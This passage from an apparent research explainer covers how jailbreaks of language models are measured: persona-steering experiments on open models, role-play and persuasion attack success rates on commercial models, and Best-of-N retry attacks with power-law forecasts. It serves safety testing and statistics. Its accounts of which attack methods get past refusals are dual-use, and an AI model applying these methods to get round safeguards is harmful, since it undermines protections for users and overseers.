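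The compliant persona almost eliminated refusals, cutting them by 96 percentage points. Harmful replies rose by only 41 points because more than half of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic. The persona had a weaker effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Removing a direction at the layer where it was just added mostly cancels the addition, so the 96.8% in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Layer 22 is a fairer test. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. This shows that the persona direction mattered and that the result wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the activations.

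Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late, after the model has computed whether to refuse. Their evidence is that strengthening the refusal direction at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, whereas strengthening it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. But they added the persona by steering the model at layer 20, so it could not have affected earlier layers. Chowdhury and colleagues used real role-play prompts on the same Llama model and found influential parts in layers 10, 12 and 15. Steering of this kind may work at the late stage, while a role written in the prompt starts to have an effect earlier.

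The direction also may not represent a persona, because the instructions behind it are mostly about whether to answer rather than who is answering. In Llama, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18, so it isn't simply that direction reversed, which would give −1. Its similarity to the assistant axis was only 0.10. A model can apparently become more compliant without moving far from the assistant role, so an attacker may not need an exotic character.

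Bosco and Srinivasan derived a persona direction from a role-play prompt by measuring how the prompt changed the activations for harmful requests. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers and carries information forward in a running internal state. They tried strengthening refusal, suppressing the persona, and doing both.

| Change to Falcon-Mamba-7B | Role-play attack success |
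|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38.0% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona hardly helped by itself, so if the two changes worked independently, combining them should have left about 37% of attacks successful. The actual figure was less than half of that. In a version of the test that strengthened refusal at several layers, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before, but at least 28 of those went on to comply. This suggests that the role, which was still in the context, led the model back to complying after a safe opening. Suppressing the persona seems to have weakened this effect, but it only helped once something else had started a refusal.

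The method needs different settings for each model, and the researchers don't claim that it generalises. On Mistral-7B, which does use attention, the combination lowered the success rate of role-play attacks only from 86.0% to 51.0%. In another test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. Against a different persona attack, a version applied to Mistral's attention output cut the success rate from 97.0% to 5.0%, but that result comes from a single run.

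Steering shows what a change in the activations can do, but a prompt may not have the same effect, because a written role changes many things in the activations at once. All of these experiments also need access to a model's internals, so they cover open models, most of them small. They provide a plausible mechanism for role-play jailbreaks, but we can't use them to estimate how often role-play works on the strongest commercial models.

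### How well role-play works on commercial models

Personas can also remove most of a commercial model's refusals without making many more of its answers harmful. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find personas that made GPT-4o refuse less. On the AdvBench requests, refusals fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. The model mostly deflected the requests without openly declining them. This is partly because the search rewarded personas for avoiding refusals, whether or not the answers were harmful.

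The same personas were more dangerous when combined with other attacks. On GPT-4o, a persuasion attack alone succeeded on 54.6% of requests, and adding a persona raised that to 71.2%. A tester who tried the persona alone and looked only at harmful answers would have concluded that it made almost no difference.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted a jailbreak as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the reply harmful.

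| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, which may use role-play | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

DAN-style prompts, the attack that made role-play famous, hardly work on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The first row combines six kinds of template, most of which have nothing to do with role-play, but its counts still limit how often the DAN-style prompts could have worked. Even if they produced every success in that row, they would have worked on only 1.0% of the requests for Opus 4.8 (80 successes) and 0.2% for Fable 5 (17 successes).

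Persuasive rewrites use appeals to authority and hypothetical situations as well as role-play, and the results don't separate the three. The rewrites worked much better on Fable 5.1 than on the older Fable 5, and they succeeded 45.6% of the time on requests about psychological manipulation. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may come from better attacks. Still, the contrast between fixed templates and fresh rewrites is what we would expect if developers had trained their models on the known templates without resolving the conflict between playing along and refusing.

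Claude's results don't carry over to every developer's models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It reports many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard's tests weren't specific to role-play, but role-play was the most successful strategy in Cisco's multi-turn tests.

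Claims of a professional purpose can still work too. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a request presented as graduate-level research got harmful answers from both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first message. Opus also complied with a request presented as network testing. Five conversations per model are too few to estimate how often such claims succeed.

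## Why does one refusal say so little?

One refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model may reply differently to the same request next time. A model that refuses a harmful request only once in 20 tries could still produce that refusal, so a single refusal barely rules out even that model. A tester needs about 300 refusals in a row to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the chance of an unsafe answer is below 1%.

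### How often the same request gets a different answer

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and contained no jailbreak. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so a new seed normally produces different random numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows how many requests got more than one label.

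| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Many of these changes are less serious than a switch from refusing to complying. The average for all 20 runs is 24.9%, but it falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. Many of the least stable requests asked for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what a model should do. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% got their most common label in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 self-harm requests varied that much.

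Larsen also gives each request a stability score, which is the share of its replies that have the most common label. At temperature zero the average score was 0.977, so about one reply in 43 had a different label. At temperature 1.0 it was 0.942, or about one in 17. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe, because a request that gets a harmful answer every time also scores 1.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen took the most common label over the 20 runs as the truth and found that a single test, meaning one randomly chosen reply, disagreed with it 7.5% of the time. When the temperature was fixed, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at 1.0.

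The 7.5% figure is too reassuring for safety testing. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the method records the request as one the model refuses. A tester who saw one of the 19 refusals would count as correct, despite missing the one unsafe reply. The figure measures how often a reply differs from the model's usual one, which is a poor guide to how often a single test misses a rare unsafe answer.

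Some of the label changes come from the judge rather than the model. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text in all five runs for 154 requests (17.6% of the set), but the judge labeled the identical copies differently in 9 of those cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in only 1 of the 643 cases with identical replies. The models' own replies varied too. Qwen produced at least two different texts for the other 82.4% of requests, even though temperature zero should have removed all chance.

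### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, but the scores can still vary slightly between runs. Computers store these numbers with limited digits and round after each step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they also do billions of additions for each token.

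The order of addition can change because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, argues that this is the main reason hosted models' outputs vary at temperature zero. The post disputes a common explanation, that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. It says the calculations that produce a model's text normally avoid that problem, and an identical batch gives an identical result. But users can't see or control the rest of the batch, so to them the output varies unpredictably.

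To measure the effect, the lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

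Rounding differences are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost equal. In the two-token example from the first section, where refusal scored 4 and the answer scored 0, rounding would make no difference. If the scores were 4.0000 and 3.9999, rounding could determine whether the model refused. It can also affect the outcome indirectly by changing an early word, which then changes the rest of the reply.

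Batching appears to have only a small effect on refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared replies to the same prompts in different batches. On three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the batch seemed to change the safety label 0.51% of the time. Kadadekar then checked 63 suspicious cases by hand and found only 17 real changes. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automated scoring had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one case in 600, although it depends on one reviewer's judgement.

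A further test on 15 models found no general tendency for batching to make replies less safe. The apparent rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model, and 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal while 81 changed the other way. Kadadekar then reran 55 small-model cases whose scores had changed before. The label changed again in 22 cases with standard software and in none with software that isn't affected by batch size. This is good evidence that batching causes the changes, but the 55 cases were known to be sensitive, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often labels change in general.

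Larsen's rates at temperature zero, 4.9% to 12.0%, are much higher. They aren't directly comparable because they cover five runs per request and include partial answers. Also, no one checked Larsen's labels by hand. Kadadekar's review removed nearly three quarters of the apparent changes, and a similar review might remove many of Larsen's.

A hosted model can also change from one week to the next. The company that runs it may replace the weights, edit the system prompt, adjust a filter or move the model to other hardware, and doesn't have to announce any of this. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same weights may produce different numbers on a different graphics processor or with a different version of PyTorch, a widely used software library. An outside tester sees only the replies. If a model refuses a request in March and answers it in April, the company may have changed something, or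 the tester may have got a different random draw. If *p* stayed at 10%, a refusal followed by an unsafe answer would occur 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1).

### Why a repeatable answer is still only one draw

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that can make output repeatable even at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed with each request, and the same request with the same seed produces the same reply. The feature slows the software by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version.

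Fixing the random seed makes a test repeatable, which helps with finding bugs and checking other people's results, but it doesn't make the test more informative about safety. If a model refuses a request with seed 42, it will refuse every time the tester reruns the request with that seed, and the tester still won't know whether it would refuse with seed 43. Users of a chat service get different seeds, so together they see the whole range of replies the model can give, including the rare ones.

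Testing only at temperature zero can also miss unsafe answers. In the two-token example, the model refuses every time at temperature zero but begins an unsafe answer about once in 56 tries at temperature 1. The newest commercial models described earlier don't offer temperature zero, so their users always receive sampled replies.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testers can miss if they see only the reply a model gives when it always takes the most probable token. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once this way, then 10,000 more times at temperature 1. An automated judge scored the replies.

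| Model | Requests with a harmful top-scoring reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave five harmful replies by the usual measure, but after 10,000 samples they differed by 10 percentage points. So for most requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an unsafe answer was possible even though the top-scoring reply was safe. That answer may still have been unlikely, because a single harmful reply in 10,000 puts a request in the last column.

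With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could raise false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that the judge did better than this, because it flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in every 100,000 replies. It could have made more mistakes on other models' replies, but judging errors alone could not easily explain the large differences between models.

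### What a run of refusals rules out

Suppose each attempt has the same single-attempt success probability, *p*, and the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the others. Each attempt is safe with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1%, one test misses the fault 99% of the time. Ten tests find it 9.6% of the time, and 300 find it 95% of the time. The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer for other values of *p*.

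| True value of p | 1 test | 10 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

A tester usually has the opposite problem, because they know how many refusals they saw and want to know what *p* could be. The standard approach is to find the value of *p* at which such a run of refusals would have only a 5% chance of happening:

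(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true *p* were higher than this, the chance of *n* refusals in a row would be below 5%, so the tester rejects those values.

For large *n*, there is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the equation (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The equation then becomes −*np* ≈ −2.996, so

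p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well from about 30 trials upwards, as the table shows.

| Refusals in a row, no unsafe answer | 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 3 | 63% | not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten times as many refusals lower the bound about tenfold. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, since ln(0.01) is about −4.6, and a tester would need roughly 460 refusals to lower the bound to 1%.

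One refusal gives a bound of 95% because it rules out very little, not because *p* is probably high. Few people would believe that a leading chat model answers 95% of requests for bomb instructions. Their doubt comes from what they already know about the model, such as its training and earlier tests, and one more refusal adds very little to it. The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true *p*, a bound calculated this way will be too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

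The calculation also depends on conditions that a real test can easily break:

- **The attempts must be separate draws.** Replaying the same seed 300 times gives one observation, and the bound stays at 95%. Repeated runs at temperature zero can come close to this. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text in all five of Larsen's runs for 73.4% of the requests.
- **The system has to stay the same.** If the company updates the model after 200 refusals, the next 100 refusals give a bound of 3% for the new version. The earlier 200 apply to a model that no longer exists.
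- **The judge has to recognise unsafe answers.** With a judge that misses half of them, 300 apparent refusals limit the rate of *detected* failures to 1%, and the true rate could be 2%.
- **The request and its context must not change.** A bound for one wording doesn't carry over to another. Angell and colleagues report that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

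Many benchmarks send each request only once. If a benchmark sends 300 randomly chosen requests and the model refuses them all, the average *p* for requests of that kind is probably below 1%. But a single request can have a much higher *p* than the average. If one of the 300 had a *p* of 50%, the model would still have had an even chance of refusing it in the test.

### What one unsafe answer shows

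No number of refusals can prove that *p* is zero, but a single unsafe answer proves that it is above zero, provided the judge labelled the answer correctly and the test worked as intended. A developer who has claimed that a model never answers a certain request therefore has to withdraw the claim after one confirmed failure.

A tester who tries a request once and gets an unsafe answer learns almost nothing about the size of *p*, the probability that the request gets an unsafe answer. The 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the request may work every time, or the tester may have been unusually lucky. One unsafe answer in 100 attempts is more informative, because it suggests that *p* is about 1%. Even then, the interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so its upper end is roughly 200 times its lower end.

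Published screenshots of unsafe answers are particularly hard to interpret because they rarely come with the number of failed attempts. Suppose 10,000 people each try the same request once on a model whose chance of giving an unsafe answer, *p*, is 0.01%. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets an unsafe answer and can post it online. Someone who tried once on a model with a *p* of 50% could post the same screenshot. Either post shows that the failure is possible, but the next person who tries is 5,000 times more likely to get an unsafe answer from the second model.

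People can make a similar mistake when they check a repair. A developer sees an unsafe answer, changes the model and sends the request again. The model refuses, and the developer concludes that the change worked. If *p* was 10% before and the change did nothing, the model would still have a 90% chance of refusing the next time and a 59% chance of refusing five times in a row. To tell whether the repair worked, the developer needs to know how often the old version failed and run enough new attempts to detect a difference.

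### From a small probability to many failures

A probability that seems negligible in a test can still produce many unsafe answers when a large number of people use a model. The expected number of failures is the number of requests, *Q*, multiplied by the probability that each one fails:

expected failures = Q × p

If *p* is 0.1%, a million such requests would produce 1,000 failures on average, usually give or take a few dozen if the attempts were independent. A test with 300 attempts would miss the problem 74% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million refusals in a row.

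The expected number of failures differs from the chance of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and treat the expected count of 1 as the chance of a failure. The chance is actually 63%, so about 37% of days would have none. The two numbers are nearly the same only when both are far below 1.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied the formula to measured failure rates. The study tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. In an ordinary test, with three replies per prompt at temperature zero, two of the models had similar safety scores, 0.978 for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B, where 1 is perfect. Broadwater then collected 100 replies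 per prompt from each model and calculated the expected number of failures in 100,000 queries, which depended heavily on what counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful replies and replies without a clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and incoherent replies | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

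Gemma was the less safe model by every definition, but the difference ranged from 2.5 times to 11.4 times. About 6% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies were incoherent. A company might reasonably count these as product faults, but they don't help anyone do harm. The judge also failed replies that gave harmless advice without explicitly declining the harmful part, so the 19,504 figure for Gemma includes many replies that some people would consider safe.

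Extra samples can't explain all of the contrast between the nearly equal scores and the very different failure counts, which Broadwater presents as evidence that shallow testing hides risk. Taking more replies makes an average more precise but doesn't tend to lower it. Under the study's scoring rules, which give half a point to a reply without a clear refusal, Gemma's 100-reply results work out to a score of about 0.88, and GPT-OSS-20B's to about 0.92. Both are well below the scores from three replies on the same prompts at the same temperature. The gap is too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the replies were scored.

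A few samples can miss prompts that fail only occasionally. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three replies, but some of these pairs did fail with more replies. Three safe replies are weak evidence because the upper bound on the failure rate *p* is still 63%, and a prompt that fails 10% of the time would produce three safe replies 73% of the time.

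The failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt. That is enough to spot a prompt that fails often, but not to rule out rare failures. After 50 safe replies in a row, *p* could still be as high as 5.8%, or 58,000 failures in a million such requests.

The two studies have the same author, the same method and the same four models, so they don't confirm each other independently. Their temperature results also differ. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* reports that failures became more common at higher temperatures. The other study found little change in three of the models, while GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. This can happen when a model's most probable reply is a failure, because a higher temperature makes that reply less likely, as in the two-token example.

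Failures at temperature zero don't by themselves show that a model behaves randomly, because an overall failure rate, such as an attack success rate (ASR), doesn't separate prompts that always fail from prompts that fail occasionally. For example, Gemma's 5.4% rate of harmful replies is about what would result if five of 90 prompts failed every time and the rest never did.

Broadwater notes that the formula for expected failures assumes independent replies, and that server conditions may make real replies correlated. The expected number is the same either way, as long as *p* is the correct average, but correlation affects how widely the real number can vary. For example, a service might have no failures for months, then thousands in one day because a faulty update made the model fail on every request. Its long-run average could be the same as that of a service that fails a few times every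 day.

The choice of *Q* matters more. Gemma's 5,361 failures would occur in 100,000 queries like the 90 test prompts, which all came from risk categories such as fraud, weapons and privacy violations. Most people ask a chat model for help with emails or homework. If one query in 1,000 were risky, 100,000 queries would include 100 risky ones and produce about five harmful replies. A company can use a measured *p* to forecast failures in its own service only if it also knows how often its users send risky requests.

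## How fast does risk grow when an attacker can retry?

An attack that almost always fails on the first try can succeed against most requests within a few thousand tries. How fast the risk grows depends on how *p*, the probability that a single try succeeds, varies across requests, so the success rate after one try doesn't determine the rate after a hundred. Researchers can forecast success rates fairly well up to about ten times as many tries as they tested, but they disagree about which formula holds beyond that.

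If each attempt at a single request independently has probability *p* of producing an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Tests cover many requests, so researchers report ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the ordinary attack success rate, with one attempt per request.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

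In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program makes many slightly different copies of a harmful request, for example by randomly changing letters and capitalization, and sends them to the model until one gets an unsafe answer. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and no skill at writing prompts.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 copies of each. They also read every answer that their automated judge had flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they sent each request once in its original wording, Claude answered one of the 159 (0.6%) and Gemini answered none. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model hardened with circuit breakers, the defence described earlier.

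Much of this success came within the first 100 copies per request, when the rate had already reached 50% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude. The GPT-4o run with 100 copies cost about $9. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates don't describe current ones, but later work on retries still builds on this study.

With 500 attempts per request, copies with altered text succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeats of the original wording, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues also took copies that had worked and sent each one another 100 times. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time, and the Gemini models about 15%. This suggests that some copies are much more effective than others, though even those usually fail about half the time or more. If every copy of a request had the same *p*, resending one that had worked would succeed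 no more often than sending a new one, and Claude's rate would be far below 46%, since 100 different copies had been enough for only 41% of the requests.

Examples in the context also make retries more effective. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a many-shot attack with 100 examples succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests by itself. Adding those examples to best-of-N cut the number of copies needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A tester who saw only the 6.3% figure would have underestimated how much the examples helped an attacker who could retry.

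Across models, the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the data. The left side is zero when every request has succeeded and grows as the success rate falls. Claude's two published success rates, 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, give *a* = 3.2 and *b* = 0.28. With these values, the formula gives 63% at N = 1,000 and 88% at N = 100,000. The success rate keeps rising, but each of these increases takes about ten times as many attempts as the last.

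Hughes and colleagues tested the power law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the attack success rate at 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, and GPT-4o's curve bent slightly away from the power law, towards higher success rates. Both deviations matter for the later dispute about the formula.

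### Why ASR@1 doesn't determine ASR@N

Three invented sets of requests each have an average *p* of 1%. In the first, every request has a *p* of exactly 1%. In the second, 1% of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do. In the third, *p* follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe the spread of a quantity between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and its average is α / (α + β). Here α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, so the average is 0.5 / 50, or 1%. About half of the requests in this set have a *p* below 0.5%, and about 8% have a *p* below one in 10,000.

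| Attempts per request (N) | Every request has p = 1% | 1% always succeed, the rest never | p follows Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 1% | 78% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 1% | 93% |

A test with one attempt per request gives the same expected result for all three sets. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker has succeeded on 63% of the requests in the first set, 1% in the second and 43% in the third.

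Some real requests are harder than others on nearly every model, so real requests don't resemble the first set. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many copies each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

The variation can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini: random text changes and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

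Defences are just as hard to compare from single attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured two defences of Gemma-2-9B. One had the model assess each request before answering and stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%, so it let through 22 times as large a share and looks clearly worse by this measure. After 100 attempts per request, however, the classifier had failed on 10 of 100 requests and the self-assessment on 12, a difference too small to show which defence is better.

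Some published rates don't show how successes are spread across requests, which this comparison requires. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also reports the success rates for recent Claude models given in the section on role-play, as shares of attempts rather than of distinct requests. The highest rate for Claude Opus 4.8, 8.52%, could therefore come from a few requests that succeed often or from many that succeed occasionally. An attacker who can keep retrying would succeed on far more requests in the second case.

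### Where the power law comes from

The power law doesn't hold for any single request. If a request has a *p* of 1%, the chance that it has produced no unsafe answer after N attempts is 0.99^N, which decays exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decay for each request in the best-of-N data, even though the average over all requests followed a power law.

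The average success rate rises much more slowly than the rate for any one request because the easy requests drop out early, leaving the attacker with harder and harder ones. After N attempts, an attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the requests whose *p* is well above 1/N and has probably failed on those whose *p* is well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore close to the share with a *p* below 1/N. In the invented Beta set, about 8% of requests have a *p* below one in 10,000, and 7% are unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

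Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). The hardest requests therefore determine the long-run exponent. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with the attack's success rate rising faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the available attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow the average. The paper shares several authors and all its jailbreak data with the work by Hughes and colleagues, so it explains their curve but doesn't confirm it on new models.

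A company that wants to forecast failures in its own service needs to look at the other end of the distribution, at the requests most likely to draw an unwanted answer. Users keep sending new requests, and these will cause failures first. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest probabilities of an unwanted answer among test queries to forecast how risk grows with the scale of deployment.

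### Forecasting from a hundred attempts to a thousand

Feng and colleagues, from the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research, turned the idea into a forecasting method by assuming that *p* follows a Beta distribution across requests. For large N, the unbroken share is then

1 − ASR@N ≈ c · N^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Here it is only used to calculate the constant *c*, which is about 7.02 for the invented set with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5. At N = 10,000 the formula gives 7.02 / 100, so 7.0% of requests remain unbroken and ASR@N is 93%, as in the table.

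At N = 100, the same formula gives an unbroken share of 70%, but the correct figure is 57%. The formula is an approximation that works only when N is much larger than β. For smaller N, the paper corrects it by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 57%.

The exponent α determines how quickly the attacker makes progress. With α = 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. With α = 0.25, halving it takes 16 times as many. The paper reverses this in one passage, stating that risk grows quickly when α is small, but its formulas are correct.

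The Beta law is closely related to the law Hughes and colleagues had fitted. When ASR@N is near 1, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to 1 − ASR@N, so both formulas describe the same power law and *b* is the same as α. The formulas differ at lower success rates. When ASR@N is 43%, for example, −log(ASR@N) is 0.84 and 1 − ASR@N is 0.57.

To make a forecast, a tester sends each request *n* times and counts the unsafe answers. The tester then finds the values of α and β that make those counts most probable, and extends the measured result to a larger N:

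1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n / N)^α

The Beta method uses the whole distribution to estimate how many of the requests with no unsafe answers in 100 attempts have a small but positive *p*. A simpler method, which calculates 1 − (1 − *p*)^N from each request's observed success rate, would set *p* to zero for all of these requests and forecast that no number of retries would break them. In the invented Beta set, 57% of the requests would fall into this group, so the simpler method could never forecast a success rate above about 43%.

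Feng and colleagues compared the Beta method with the simple method on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The Beta forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simple forecasts by 12.04. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, scored by one of the judges, the measured rate was 92.6%, the Beta forecast was 89.4% and the simple forecast was 77.2%.

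In five of the 12 combinations, the measured rate was above 98%, which makes an accurate forecast easier. Without those five, the Beta method's average error rises to 2.3 points, which is still small. The method also does reasonably well at estimating how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, it estimated that random text changes would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and the measured number was 484.

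The fitted α applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests used to measure it. A developer who measures it for random misspellings can't reuse it for role-play attacks or for a new version of the model.

### Two kinds of retry

An attacker can retry by changing the wording of a request or by asking for another reply to the same wording. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) counts these separately, with N variations of the request and M replies to each. The two kinds of retry aren't interchangeable, because replies to the same variation all depend on how well that wording works.

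Suppose 10% of a request's variations produce an unsafe answer half the time and the other 90% never do, so the average *p* is 5%. The table shows three ways to use 20 attempts.

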